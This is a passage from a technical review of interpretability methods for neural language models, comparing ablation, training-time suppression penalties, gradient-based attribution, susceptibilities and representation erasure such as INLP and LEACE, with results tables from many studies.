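| Copying | Mixed; worse on Natural Stories and MECO | Mixed; worse on MECO |

The penalties often reduced the decline without eliminating it. On Dundee, the models with suppressed SAS fitted worse than the ordinary model around the usual turning point, but then declined less and ended with a better fit. The paper describes the benefit of suppressing SAS as robust across datasets, but later lists MECO as an exception where suppression made the fit worse.

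Aoyama and Wilcox conclude that the specialised heads don't directly worsen the fit. They think the transition in which these heads appear changes what the model learns afterwards, and that this later learning worsens the fit. They are more cautious in their closing discussion than in the abstract, and call the results somewhat inconclusive.

The data are compatible with this explanation but don't establish it. The two tests differ in more than timing, since the ablations removed one head at a time and the penalties acted on every head throughout training. If several heads do the same job, removing one may change little even if together they cause the whole decline. The missing test is to ablate all the specialised heads at once in a finished model. If the fit recovered, the heads themselves would be responsible. Otherwise, the case for later learning would be much stronger.

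The penalties may also have helped by making the models worse. Fit peaks early in training and tends to be lower in larger, more capable models, so anything that weakens a model might preserve fit. The models with suppressed SAS scored lower on grammar, and those with suppressed copying used earlier text less. Comparing models with equal loss on ordinary text would help rule this out.

The mixed results for copying are even harder to interpret. Aoyama and Wilcox calculated that penalty on separate random sequences. This version failed for Şahin and colleagues because their model kept copying in natural text. The weaker use of earlier text suggests that Aoyama and Wilcox's penalty had some effect on natural text, but prefix-matching scores near zero on random sequences don't prove that the model had stopped copying.

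### Is the damage specific to one task?

A component can matter for a task simply because it matters for nearly everything the model does. Li and Subramani (2026) tested this in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* using circuits, small sets of components that researchers hold responsible for a behaviour. They identified circuits for six tasks, including addition and indirect object identification (IOI), in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters.

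Circuits made of whole attention heads and layers were consistent across examples of the same task. With one selection method, the components that recurred in at least half of a task's examples made up a median of 88.6% of each example's circuit. For most tasks, removing these components did more damage than removing a random set of the same size and make-up. But removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more, on average, than removing another task's circuit. With another selection method, the difference was 5.4 points.

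Circuits made of individual neurons had the opposite problem. Removing them mainly harmed the right task, but the recurring neurons made up only about 4% of the circuit for each example. The circuits also depended heavily on the selection method. Two methods' circuits for the same task overlapped less (0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1) than one method's circuits for two different tasks (0.56).

If removing a set of heads ruins addition, that alone doesn't show that the model needs them for addition in particular. Researchers should also measure the damage to unrelated tasks, as Chen and colleagues did when they compared BERT's grammar scores with its GLUE scores.

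### Can researchers find a backup after removing a circuit?

Gong and colleagues looked for backup heads by removing the main heads and ranking the rest by how much their importance grew. This ranking placed a known backup head above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that examined only the intact model. Removing other sets of three heads did similar damage but didn't reveal the backups, so the method depends on which heads are removed, not just on the amount of damage.

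They also tried the method on induction heads in eight other models. The heads they selected restored more of the missing behaviour than random heads did in all eight models, but more than the next-strongest induction heads in only five. Across 12 further tests, the growth in a head's importance correlated only weakly with how much repair it did (average rank correlation 0.12). The method works very well on the circuit researchers know best but is much less reliable elsewhere.

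Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026), in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, studied how four models choose between people and things when completing sentences such as "The bridge was inspected by the" (a word like "engineer") and "The bridge was flooded by the" (a word like "storm"). Ablating the 20 most important connections between components left at most 6% of the models' ability to separate the two cases, while ablating the most damaging alternative set of 20 left at least 58%. After removing either the top 20 connections or the whole circuit, they searched the rest of the network for a backup circuit and found none that worked.

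The 20 connections are clearly important, but the search for a backup adds little to that finding. If the entire remaining network retained no more than 6% of the ability, there was little reason to expect a smaller part of it to do much better. The ablation also made a backup harder to find, because it replaced each connection's signal with its value from the opposite sentence. Any backup therefore had to overcome 20 connections carrying the wrong answer. The researchers acknowledge that their test can't rule out a backup spread over much of the network. It also can't show that a network trained without those connections would fail to learn the distinction.

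### Clamping features before or after learning

Ablating features can have different effects during generation and during fine-tuning, as a small study of insecure code illustrates. In *Learning from Negative Examples*, Enkhbayar (2025) fine-tuned a language model on insecure code labelled with warnings not to use it. The model then produced insecure code in 76.7% of its answers, up from 16.7%. When Enkhbayar clamped four associated features to zero during generation, the rate remained at 88%. Clamping the same features during fine-tuning reduced it to 0%.

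Enkhbayar thinks other pathways compensated when the features were clamped only during generation. But the features may have been needed to learn the habit and not to carry it out, or clamping them may have disrupted fine-tuning in general. Clamping four unrelated features during fine-tuning would help separate these explanations. The study has a single author, covers only code and uses models with at most 3 billion parameters. Clamping is also a stricter intervention than a penalty, so the study illustrates how the methods can disagree but isn't strong evidence about why.

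### Where ablation and suppression agree and disagree

| Ablation | Suppression during training | Usual explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Large damage | High cost | The trained network uses the feature, and training found no good substitute. Both methods may also have damaged something else, such as general access to nearby words. |
| Large damage | Low cost | The trained network relies on the feature, but another network can learn to do without it, as with the link between brackets. Unfamiliar activations, co-adaptation or vestigial structure may also have exaggerated the ablation damage. |
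| Little damage | High cost | Other components share the work or compensate when one is missing, but the penalty suppresses them all. The feature may also matter only during learning, or the penalty may have had an off-target effect or led training to a poor solution. |
| Little damage | Low cost | The task doesn't require the feature, as with the stray letter c. Alternatively, the function survives in a form that neither method touched. |

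## Does gradient-based attribution give the same answer?

Ablation requires a separate run of the network for each component, which takes a lot of compute when a model has thousands of attention heads and millions of neurons. Gradients can estimate the effects of all these ablations at once. A gradient is the rate at which one number, such as the correct name's lead in logits, changes as an activation changes, and a single backward pass computes it for every activation.

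### Estimating an ablation from a slope

Let M be the chosen output score, a the activations of one component on the current text, and a′ the activations that an ablation would put in their place. The true effect of the ablation is M(a′) − M(a). Researchers commonly use three gradient formulas:

- Attribution patching: (a′ − a)·∇M(a)
- Gradient times activation: a·∇M(a)
- Integrated gradients: (a′ − a)·∫₀¹ ∇M(a + t(a′ − a)) dt

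Attribution patching assumes that the score changes at the same rate all the way from a to a′ as it does at a. Gradient times activation makes the same assumption about zero ablation to estimate how much the score would drop. Integrated gradients uses the average gradient along the path from a to a′. For a single component, this gives the exact effect by the fundamental theorem of calculus, but in practice researchers approximate the average with a few points.

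All three formulas therefore estimate the effect of changing a component in a trained network whose weights stay fixed. Like ablation, they can't show whether training would have found a substitute, and they also add approximation error.

### Saturation

The error can be very large where the network's response has levelled off. Suppose an attention head divides its attention between two tokens, and its weight on the first is 1/(1 + e^(−s)), where s is the difference between the tokens' scores. At s = 6 the weight is 0.9975, and a small change in s barely affects it. But an ablation that sets s to 0 cuts the weight to 0.5. The gradient-based estimate of this fall depends heavily on where we take the gradient.

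| Gradient taken at | Estimated fall in attention weight |
|---|---|
| s = 6 (attribution patching) | 0.015 |
| s = 3 (midpoint) | 0.27 |
| s = 0 (far end) | 1.5 |
| s = 5, 3 and 1, averaged (integrated gradients) | 0.497 |
| True fall | 0.498 |

Attribution patching finds about 3% of the true effect. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) gives a rule of thumb for this problem: a small attention weight α becomes large only once its score has changed by about log(1/α). The second token's weight here is 0.0025, so its score would have to change by about 6.

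*AtP* (2024) reports many such false negatives in language models, especially among the queries and keys from which a head computes its attention scores. To reduce them, it recomputes the attention weights exactly and uses a gradient only for the rest of the network.

Gradients can also overestimate effects. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) found that attribution patching overestimated the importance of connections between components by a factor of about two, and that its scores explained only 27% of the variation in the true effects. For the connection it examined most closely, the score changed quickly at first and then levelled off, as in the row for s = 0.

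### How large are the errors in practice?

*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) reports the most thorough measurements, covering 14 combinations of model and task. For the five components with the largest true effects, attribution patching's average error ran from 7% to 69% of the range of true effects. The error was largest on tasks that required recalling a fact.

They also worked out where the error comes from. If δ = a′ − a and H is the matrix of second derivatives of M, then

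error = ½ δᵀHδ + smaller terms.

The first term measures how much the score's response curves, and computing it takes only one extra backward pass. The curvature came mostly from later parts of the network. It was 2 to 66 times as large as the curvature at the component, and the two were practically uncorrelated. Correcting for the local curvature alone produced errors above 750%.

The table shows the errors before and after adding the curvature term, either once or in five smaller steps along the path.

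| Model and task | Attribution patching | Corrected once | Corrected in five steps | Integrated gradients, ten points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, IOI | 18% | 12% | 3% | 3% |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22% | 47% | 18% | 17% |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 52% | 43% | 41% | 41% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 20% | 8% | 4% | too expensive |

The correction usually helps, but on Pythia-410M a single correction overshot and doubled the error. On factual recall, using ten points along the path still left most of the error.

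Errors of this size can change which components look important. One GPT-2 head known to detect repeated tokens ranked 7th by its true effect, 27th by attribution patching, and 12th after the correction. Zhang and Wang also divide the curvature term by the original estimate to flag doubtful results. On Pythia-410M, this flagged 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but nearly two-thirds of the flags were false alarms.

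A newer approach is to measure a few effects exactly and use the errors to correct the other estimates. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that the errors of many components on the same prompt share a sign. They measured a small sample, took the median error and shifted the remaining estimates by that amount. On Gemma-2-9B, this reduced the average error by 17–26% compared with using the same computing time to check the largest estimates. Reusing corrections from earlier prompts was less reliable. It cut the error in average effects by at least 75% on factual recall, but raised it by 52% for one model on the IOI task.

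Gradient-based attribution may be unreliable in kinds of model where it hasn't been tested. In π0.5, a model that controls robots, *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) found no significant correlation between attribution patching's estimates and the true effects (0.09). The type of instruction change that attribution patching predicted would have the largest positive effect had a negative effect.

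### Gradients of the output and gradients of the loss

So far M has been an output score. Using the training loss instead can give a completely different answer. In the two-route network, the output is a + b, so its derivative with respect to a is 1, and gradient times activation correctly attributes the whole output to route a. The loss gradient is zero, as we saw earlier, so with the loss as M the same method attributes nothing to route a.

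The gradient with respect to a is zero because training has finished. If a small change to a could still lower the loss, gradient descent would have made it. Adding the curvature term corrects the estimate. The second derivative of the loss is 1 and ablation changes a by −1, so the term is ½ × 1 × (−1)² = 0.5, which is exactly how much ablation raises the loss.

In a large network, the loss gradients cancel only when averaged over examples. One example may push an activation up and another may push it down, so individual gradients can still be large. To find which directions the loss is sensitive to, researchers therefore square the gradients before averaging them.

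None of these estimates reveals whether there is a substitute for route a, because they all hold b fixed.

### Letting the other weights adjust

Susceptibilities come closer to suppression because they let the other weights change too. The idea comes from physics, where a material's magnetic susceptibility is how strongly it magnetises in a weak external field. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025) applied it to neural networks in *Structural Inference*. They imagine a population of networks in which those with lower loss are more common, and ask how the population average of some internal quantity changes when the loss changes slightly.

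For a suppression penalty, suppose that we draw the weights θ with probability proportional to

exp(−β(L(θ) + λR(θ))).

A larger β concentrates the population more tightly on the best networks. Writing ⟨R⟩ for the average of the penalised property,

⟨R⟩ = ∫ R e^(−β(L + λR)) dθ / ∫ e^(−β(L + λR)) dθ.

Now we raise λ slightly. Differentiating the top integral brings down a factor of −βR, which contributes −β⟨R²⟩. Differentiating the bottom one contributes +β⟨R⟩². Together they give

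d⟨R⟩/dλ = −β(⟨R²⟩ − ⟨R⟩²) = −β Var(R).

So the property's response to its own penalty is proportional to how much it already varies across the population. If some good networks have a lot of it and others have little, a slight penalty shifts the balance towards those with little. If they all have about the same amount, the penalty has almost no effect. Baker and colleagues prove more generally that any quantity's response depends on its covariance with the change in the loss. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) points out that the response can therefore be estimated from the unperturbed population, without training anything under the new loss.

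So, at least for weak penalties, a resistant property is precisely one that varies little among the good solutions. But a property can vary little for trivial reasons. For example, a head's attention weights always sum to one, so their sum has zero variance and no penalty could change it, whatever the task. A measure that has reached its maximum in every network would look just as resistant.

### Sampling is not the same as training

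Gradient descent follows one path from one starting point rather than sampling networks from this population, so it may never reach solutions that are common there. *Patterning* acknowledges that the match between ordinary training and such a population is a hypothesis with some support.

Sampling the full population is also infeasible for real networks. Baker and colleagues start from one trained network and make small noisy changes to its weights, with an extra term that pulls the weights back towards their original values. Their samples therefore come only from the neighbourhood of that solution. If a substitute lies beyond a region of high loss, the samples will miss it and the property will look more rigid than it is.

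In *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence*, Truong (2026) measured what happens when training actually continues. Truong trained small transformers to add numbers modulo 97. At various checkpoints, he or she tripled the weight decay, a standard pressure towards smaller weights, for 200 steps, then compared the test loss after 500 steps with that of an undisturbed copy. The effect was highly reproducible for a given checkpoint, with a reliability of 0.93.

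Predicting the response from internal measurements was harder. Fifteen measurements of the weights, activations and optimiser helped predict how the response varied within a run. When Truong used them to match checkpoints from different runs that would respond alike, they seemed to improve the matching by 16%, but 30% of placebo tests did at least as well. The fifteen didn't include susceptibilities, which might do better. Still, a measurement that tracks how one network's response changes during training may not predict how another network will respond.

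### What experiments on susceptibilities have found

Baker and colleagues studied a two-layer language model with 3 million parameters and 16 attention heads. For each head, they measured how the loss from varying only that head's weights would change if a particular token became more common in the data. All the heads shared the main pattern in the results, which reflected where words begin and end. The next pattern separated the heads involved in induction from the rest in all four training runs, although it accounted for less than 2% of the variation.

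They also compared susceptibilities with zero ablation, token by token, for two heads on two datasets, and found negligible correlation. The two methods evidently measure different things, so a low susceptibility doesn't show that ablating the head would be harmless.

Later work confirmed that the shape of the loss matters. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) sorted tokens by their susceptibilities in Pythia-14M and found 510 clusters. Replacing the samples with random noise around the trained weights, which ignores the loss, reduced the number to 288.

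*Patterning* tested whether susceptibilities can predict the results of retraining. The researchers used the induction pattern to choose which tokens to reweight in the training loss, then trained four new models for each weighting. Giving the selected tokens no weight almost entirely prevented induction heads from forming. Giving them four times the usual weight made the heads appear sooner, and the models often had three instead of one or two. The selected tokens were mostly repeats, so giving them no weight resembles HAPAX.

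They also tried to steer networks between the two ways of judging brackets, checking the nesting or comparing totals. They added strings meant to constrain one solution more tightly, so that fewer changes to its weights would leave the loss low. After one set of additions, all 100 retrained networks compared totals, and average accuracy on the strings missing from training fell from 31% to 0.4%. The opposite set, meant to constrain the totals solution more tightly, raised accuracy to 50%, but it loosened both solutions, the nesting one more. The researchers think the change in the data may have been too large for a first-order prediction to be accurate.

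In *Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Agents with Susceptibilities*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated mouse to find cheese on a grid. Susceptibilities singled out some of the compass directions in which the cheese could lie, and editing the agent's activations was, on average, less effective at steering it away from those directions. Susceptibilities also continued to change late in training, when the agent's behaviour was practically fixed. This is encouraging evidence that susceptibilities detect a kind of resistance, but steering a finished agent isn't the same as training a new one under a penalty.

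### When does the loss engage a concept?

In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (November 2026) used squared loss gradients to follow concepts through training. They examined Pythia models with 410 million and 1 billion parameters at 19 checkpoints. They trained linear probes for 12 concepts, including parts of speech, names and word frequency, and measured how much of the loss gradient lay in the directions those probes read.

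If g is the gradient of the next-token loss with respect to a layer's activations, and U contains the probe's k directions out of d, the share is

π = Σ‖Uᵀg‖² / Σ‖g‖²,

summed over many positions in the text. Random directions would capture a share of k/d on average, so the researchers computed log₂(π ÷ k/d). They then subtracted the same score for a control probe trained on labels assigned to words at random, and called the result Concept Energy.

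For example, 10 directions out of 1,000 would capture 1% of the squared gradient by chance. If the real probe's directions capture 4% and the control's capture 2%, their scores are 2 and 1. The Concept Energy is then 1, which means the loss is twice as sensitive to the concept's directions as to the control's.

In the smaller model, the first clear peak in Concept Energy came before the probe's steepest improvement for 11 of the 12 concepts, and at about the same time for the other. In the larger model, the peak came first for nine concepts, at the same time for two and later for one. So the loss often seems to engage a concept's directions before the concept becomes easy to read with a probe.

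That conclusion depends on using the first peak, and about 45% of the curves had more than one. If we use the highest peak instead, the number of concepts where energy came first drops to eight in one model and seven in the other. If we use the point at which half the total energy has accumulated, it drops to four in both models. For subject–verb agreement in the smaller model, energy and readability rose at about the same time (steps 357 and 297), well before the model's grammar improved (step 1,414).

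Wang and colleagues warn that Concept Energy isn't evidence that a model uses a concept. It is even weaker evidence that the model needs the concept, since the loss may be sensitive to those directions only because the model happens to store the information there. The timing could still help researchers plan a suppression experiment. If the loss shapes these directions early, researchers who wait for a probe to work well before applying a penalty may be testing whether the network can lose a structure it has already formed, rather than whether it has to form one.

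### Can gradients predict a suppression cost?

In the two-route network, the variance predicts the suppression cost exactly. If the substitute is good, low-loss solutions contain widely varying amounts of a. By the earlier formula, the lowest possible loss for a given a is ½ · c/(1 + c) · (1 − a)², so a follows a bell curve with

Var(a) = (1 + c)/(βc).

Setting a to zero in the formula for the lowest loss then gives a suppression cost of 1/(2β Var(a)).

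| Substitute | Output gradient × activation | β Var(a) | Suppression cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| c = 0.01 | 1 | 101 | 0.005 |
| c = 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.25 |
| none | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

All three rows have the same gradient but different variances. Even here, we can't extrapolate the initial response linearly. With the excellent substitute, R starts at 0.5 and initially falls at a rate of about 101 per unit of λ. A straight line would put R at about −9.6 when λ = 0.1, but R is a squared quantity and can't be negative.

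The formula for the increase in loss works because this loss is a perfect bowl with a single lowest point. Large networks have many separate solutions, such as the different attention patterns that can all handle brackets, and samples taken around one solution don't show how low the loss is at the others. There, the variance could at best predict how much adjusting the network's current solution would raise the loss.

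That would still be a useful benchmark for a penalised run. If the measured performance loss were much smaller than predicted, the network would probably have found a more distant substitute. If it were much larger, training might have missed a solution close to the ordinary one. None of the susceptibility experiments described here included this comparison, so we don't yet know how well the prediction would hold outside a toy example.

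## Does erasing the information give the same answer?

Ablation and gradient-based attribution mostly test components, such as attention heads and neurons. But a property may be spread over many components, so researchers have also tried to remove the information itself from a layer's activations. In representation erasure, they edit a trained network's activations, but not its weights, until a given class of probes can no longer detect the property. They then measure how well the network still performs.

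### Erasing one direction after another

*Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP), a three-step method designed to remove attributes such as gender from representations of text.

1. Train a linear probe to predict the property from the activations h.
2. Delete the direction w that the probe reads, by replacing h with h′ = h − (w·h)w, where w has length 1. Since w·h′ = 0, the probe now gives the same answer for every input.
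3. Train a new probe on h′, delete its direction too, and repeat until a new probe does no better than always guessing the most common label.

At that point the property is "guarded" against linear classifiers, meaning that none of them can beat that guess. The guarantee doesn't extend to other classifiers. When Ravfogel and colleagues ran 35 rounds on word vectors, a linear classifier's accuracy at telling male-associated from female-associated words fell from 100% to 49.3%, but a neural network with one hidden layer was still 85.0% accurate.

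The guarantee also applies only to the dataset as a whole. In the earlier bird example with activations a and b, no linear probe could read the background across all pictures. Among pictures with a = 1, however, b alone reveals the background, because b is 1 over water and −1 over land. Ravfogel and colleagues warn that gender could similarly be readable among nurses even if it is unreadable across all professions.

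### Erase, then watch what the model does

*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) tested whether BERT uses grammatical properties by erasing them with INLP and measuring how well the model could still predict words. One control compared the damage with the effect of deleting the same number of random directions. Another gave the model the erased labels back and trained its output layer to use them. If accuracy recovers, the missing labels are enough to account for the damage.

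The table shows the results for hidden words, which BERT originally predicted with 57–58% accuracy.

| Property erased | Directions deleted | Accuracy after erasure | Accuracy after random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 types) | 240 | 33.3% | 54.6% |
| Part of speech (45 types) | 675 | 6.0% | 24.7% |
| Grammatical relation | 820 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| Type of name (person, place, etc.) | 95 | 48.4% | 56.9% |
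| Start of a phrase | 35 | 56.9% | 57.5% |

A probe was 86% accurate at detecting whether a word started a phrase, compared with 59% for guessing, but erasing that information lowered the model's accuracy by less than one percentage point. This is another property that is readable but barely used, at least at the last layer. Erasing part of speech had a much larger effect, especially on grammatical words. Accuracy on determiners such as "the" fell from 82% to 17%, while accuracy on nouns fell only from 43% to 34%.

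The result for grammatical relations is uninformative because INLP deleted everything. BERT's activations have only 768 dimensions.

A property erased from one layer can reappear in later layers. When Elazar and colleagues left the words visible and erased part of speech from one of the first seven layers, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 percentage points. A small drop in performance after erasure at an early layer may therefore mean that later layers recovered the property.

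### Removing less

INLP may do a lot of off-target damage because it deletes so many directions. LEACE deletes far fewer because it only has to make every group's average activation the same. *LEACE* (2023) proves that no linear predictor can beat a constant guess if and only if those averages are equal.

Equal averages are enough for any linear predictor and any convex loss, such as the usual loss for classifiers. Convexity means that the loss at an average prediction is never higher than the average of the losses, so replacing every activation with its group's average can't raise the predictor's loss. If all the groups have the same average, the predictor now gives every input the same score, so the original predictor was no better than a constant guess. If the averages differ, some linear predictor can do better than a constant guess.

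The formula for the edit is

r(h) = h − S⁺PS(h − μ),

where μ is the overall average. S rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, P picks out the directions that correlate with the labels, and S⁺ undoes the rescaling. Of all linear edits that equalise the averages, this one changes the activations least. With 18 parts of speech in BERT, it removed 17 dimensions, compared with 360 for INLP.

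An earlier method used the same idea less formally. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* found in 2022 that deleting the single direction between two groups' averages kept linear classifiers from detecting gender about as well as 35 rounds of INLP did, while changing the word vectors less.

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that linear scores can still reveal information when two groups have equal averages, because the scores can rank the groups differently. Suppose the scores are −1, −1 and 2 in one group and 0, 0 and 0 in the other. Both groups average zero, but a member of the second outranks a member of the first in two-thirds of pairs, so the AUC is 0.67 rather than 0.5.

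*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated three of the BERT experiments. The table covers the version in which BERT can see the word it has to predict, so its accuracy before erasure was high (94.1%). Each cell shows accuracy after erasure, then accuracy after deleting the same number of random directions.

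| Property erased | INLP / random | LEACE / random |
|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 8.7% / 4.7% | 86.8% / 93.7% |
| Part of speech (45 types) | 14.6% / 4.9% | 71.0% / 94.0% |
| Part of speech (12 types) | 73.0% / 90.2% | 90.2% / 94.0% |

With INLP, random deletion hurt BERT's performance more than erasure did for two of the three properties, so the drops from erasing those two are not evidence that BERT uses them. With LEACE, erasure did more harm than random deletion for all three. But erasing grammatical relations lowered performance by about 7 percentage points with LEACE, compared with 85 with INLP, so most of the original drop came from INLP deleting too much.

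LEACE does so little off-target damage that researchers can apply it to every layer in turn. *LEACE* reports the results of erasing part-of-speech information this way in seven language models, measuring performance in bits per byte of text, where lower is better. Pythia-12B's score rose from 0.62 to 3.20, and LLaMA-30B's from 0.62 to 1.96. Random deletion raised neither score by more than 0.01.

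Even so, missing information can't explain all the damage. The edited Pythia-12B did worse than a predictor that uses only token frequencies and no context, which would score 2.66 on Pythia's text. The rest of the network was probably poorly suited to the edited activations, as can happen with ablation.

Retraining even a small part of a system can change the result of erasure. *LEACE* describes a classifier that predicts people's professions from BERT's representations of their biographies. Its chance of recognising a profession correctly differed between men and women by 0.198 on average. Erasing gender reduced the gap to 0.084, but it rose to 0.158 when the researchers refitted the classifier to the erased representations. This is possible after linear erasure because gender can still be readable within individual professions.

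### Deleting a probe's direction is not erasure

Many researchers delete only the direction their probe found. Jiang shows in *Refit the Probe* why this can't show whether a network needs a property. Suppose the activations contain a yes-or-no answer y twice, as h = (y, y), and a probe reads the first copy. Deleting the probe's direction leaves (0, y), so a new probe can still read y perfectly.

If the rest of the network uses the first copy, erasing that copy makes performance collapse even though the second copy still contains the information. If it uses the second, performance stays the same even though the network depends on y completely. The size of the drop therefore doesn't show whether the network needs y.

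Jiang tested this on three tasks in which the correct answer changes with each new token:

- parity, or whether a string of zeros and ones has contained an odd number of ones so far
- the current order of three objects after a series of rearrangements
- nesting depth in strings with two kinds of bracket

The small networks had four layers and came in five designs: a transformer, two versions of Mamba (a newer design that carries a running state from token to token) and two older recurrent designs. Training each design on each task with four random seeds produced 60 networks.

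After Jiang deleted one direction, a new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the original probe's in 58 of the 60 cases. On average, the target remained readable in every combination of task and design, even after Jiang deleted every direction that the original probe used.

Some bracket networks lost about a third of their accuracy when one direction was deleted. In Jiang's main results, the drop for parity and rearrangements was at most 4.9%, but an appendix gives 19% and 32% for two of the parity designs. The target was still readable after the deletion, so these drops don't show whether the networks needed it, whichever figures are correct.

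Jiang then used INLP to delete up to 100 of the 128 directions, and measured

relative drop = (original accuracy − accuracy after erasure) / (original accuracy − chance).

A drop of 1 means the network can only guess. For parity and rearrangements, the average drop was between 0.78 and 0.98 in nine of the ten combinations, while deleting equally many random directions caused a drop of at most 0.04. In the bracket networks, deleting 100 random directions was already very destructive, so deleting 32 is a fairer comparison. In the transformers, deleting 32 probe directions caused a drop of 0.83, compared with 0.04 for random ones.

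Two pretrained models gave similar results after fine-tuning on the tasks with four seeds each. Jiang deleted up to 256 of their 768 directions.

| Model and task | Relative drop | Drop for random directions | New probe's accuracy (chance) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, parity | 0.71 | 0.02 | 54% (50%) |
| Mamba-130M, parity | 0.89 | 0.01 | 64% (50%) |
| Pythia-160M, brackets | 0.92 | 0.42 | 42% (9%) |
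| Mamba-130M, brackets | 0.71 | 0.10 | 49% (9%) |

The erasure was often incomplete. A new probe performed at chance on only 4 of the 16 fine-tuned models. The results also varied a lot between seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.35 for Pythia on parity.

Jiang concludes that the readable representations are load-bearing. That is probably true, but the parity result is less informative than it sounds. The erased property is the answer the network has to give, and Jiang usually erased it at or near the last layer. If no information about the answer remains just before the output, the network can only guess. The bracket transformers are more interesting, because Jiang erased depth after the first layer and the three later layers could, in principle, have recomputed it.

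A small Mamba network trained on parity is an exception. After Jiang deleted 23 directions from its last layer, a new linear probe scored 51.4%, practically chance, but the network still solved the task. The answer had to pass through those activations, so they must still have contained it in a form the probe couldn't detect. Jiang acknowledges that removing non-linear encodings is still an open problem.

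A probe's accuracy is also a poor guide to where deleting its direction will do the most harm. In the pretrained Mamba, probes for nesting depth were most accurate after the last layer, but deleting the probe's direction there reduced performance by 0.7%. Doing the same four layers earlier reduced it by 46%.

### Training against an adversary

Researchers can also build erasure into training by having the network learn to defeat an adversary, as in the earlier toy task with the stray letter c. The network minimises

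L_task − λL_adversary,

where L_adversary is the adversary's loss. This is a suppression penalty with R = −L_adversary. Unlike a fixed probe, an adversary can follow a property that moves, at least in principle.

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, trained small recurrent networks to predict either a tweet's sentiment or whether it mentioned another user. An adversary was trained alongside each network to predict the writer's race, gender or age. The data were balanced, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. The researchers then trained a fresh classifier to predict the same attribute. Each cell below shows the result without an adversary, then with one.

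| Task and attribute | Task accuracy | Fresh classifier's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 67.4% / 64.7% | 64.5% / 56.0% |
| Mentions, race | 81.2% / 81.5% | 71.5% / 63.1% |
| Mentions, gender | 77.5% / 75.6% | 60.1% / 58.5% |
| Mentions, age | 74.7% / 72.5% | 59.4% / 57.3% |

The adversaries ended up scoring close to 50%. In the sentiment network, the adversary scored 49.0% and the fresh classifier 56.0%, although both had the same design and used the same data. As with the letter c, the adversary's failure didn't mean that the information was gone.

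Training against five adversaries at once slightly reduced the fresh classifier's accuracy on race, from 56.0% to 54.8%, but with ten, the network couldn't learn the sentiment task at all. An experimenter who looked only at task performance might have taken that failure as a sign that the network needed to represent race.

A fresh classifier can be misleading too. Barrett, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited*, re-examined the mention task and found that the fresh classifier did poorly on new tweets, even from the same source, apparently because it had relied on correlations specific to the original sample. On the sentiment task, however, Elazar and Goldberg had found that accuracy on race rose to 59.7% on 166,000 new tweets. It's therefore worth testing any fresh probe on new data before concluding that a property has survived.

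### A cost that follows from correlation alone

Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, prove that making a network's predictions independent of an attribute must reduce accuracy if the attribute is correlated strongly enough with the right answer.

Let Y be the correct answer and Ŷ the network's prediction, each either 0 or 1. The attribute divides the inputs into two groups, and the correct answer is 1 for a share p₀ of the first group and p₁ of the second. If the predictions are independent of the attribute, the network predicts 1 for the same share q of each group.

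In either group, the error rate is the average of |Y − Ŷ|. This can't be smaller than the difference between the averages of Y and Ŷ, so

error₀ ≥ |p₀ − q| and error₁ ≥ |p₁ − q|.

Adding the two gives

error₀ + error₁ ≥ |p₀ − q| + |q − p₁| ≥ |p₀ − p₁|.

The last step holds because the distance from p₀ to q plus the distance from q to p₁ is at least the distance from p₀ to p₁. If the correct answer is 1 for 30% of one group and 70% of the other, the two groups' error rates must add up to at least 0.4. With groups of equal size, at least 20% of all predictions will be wrong.

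A better optimiser or architecture can't avoid this. But the increase in error doesn't show how the network makes its predictions. A network might predict people's incomes from their occupations and working hours without a feature for gender. If men and women in the data have different incomes, its predictions will still be correlated with gender, and making them independent of gender can raise its error. The bound therefore supports the fourth sense of "need", that any sufficiently accurate solution must carry some information about the attribute, in whatever form.

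Parity is the extreme case because the attribute is the answer itself. This makes p₀ = 0 and p₁ = 1, so the error rates must add up to at least 1. The same reasoning applies to part of speech in BERT. The hidden word usually determines its part of speech, so a model with no information about part of speech can't predict the word reliably, however it works inside.

The bound can also show that suppression was incomplete. In an unbalanced version of their data, Elazar and Goldberg drew 80% of the tweets with one label, and 20% of those with the other, from one racial group. Predictions independent of race could then be at most 70% accurate. The sentiment network trained against an adversary scored 76.8%. If the test tweets had the same 80/20 split, its predictions must still have depended on race.

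The measured error can also be larger than the bound. Zhao and Gordon trained networks to predict from US census records whether someone earned at least $50,000 a year. In those records, 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women did. If the shares of men and women predicted to be high earners differ by g, the bound becomes |p₀ − p₁| − g, where p₀ and p₁ are the actual shares.

| Adversary's weight | Difference g | Lowest possible sum of error rates | Actual sum |
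|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 0.189 | 0.008 | 0.275 |
| 5 | 0.032 | 0.165 | 0.295 |
| 50 | 0.028 | 0.169 | 0.360 |

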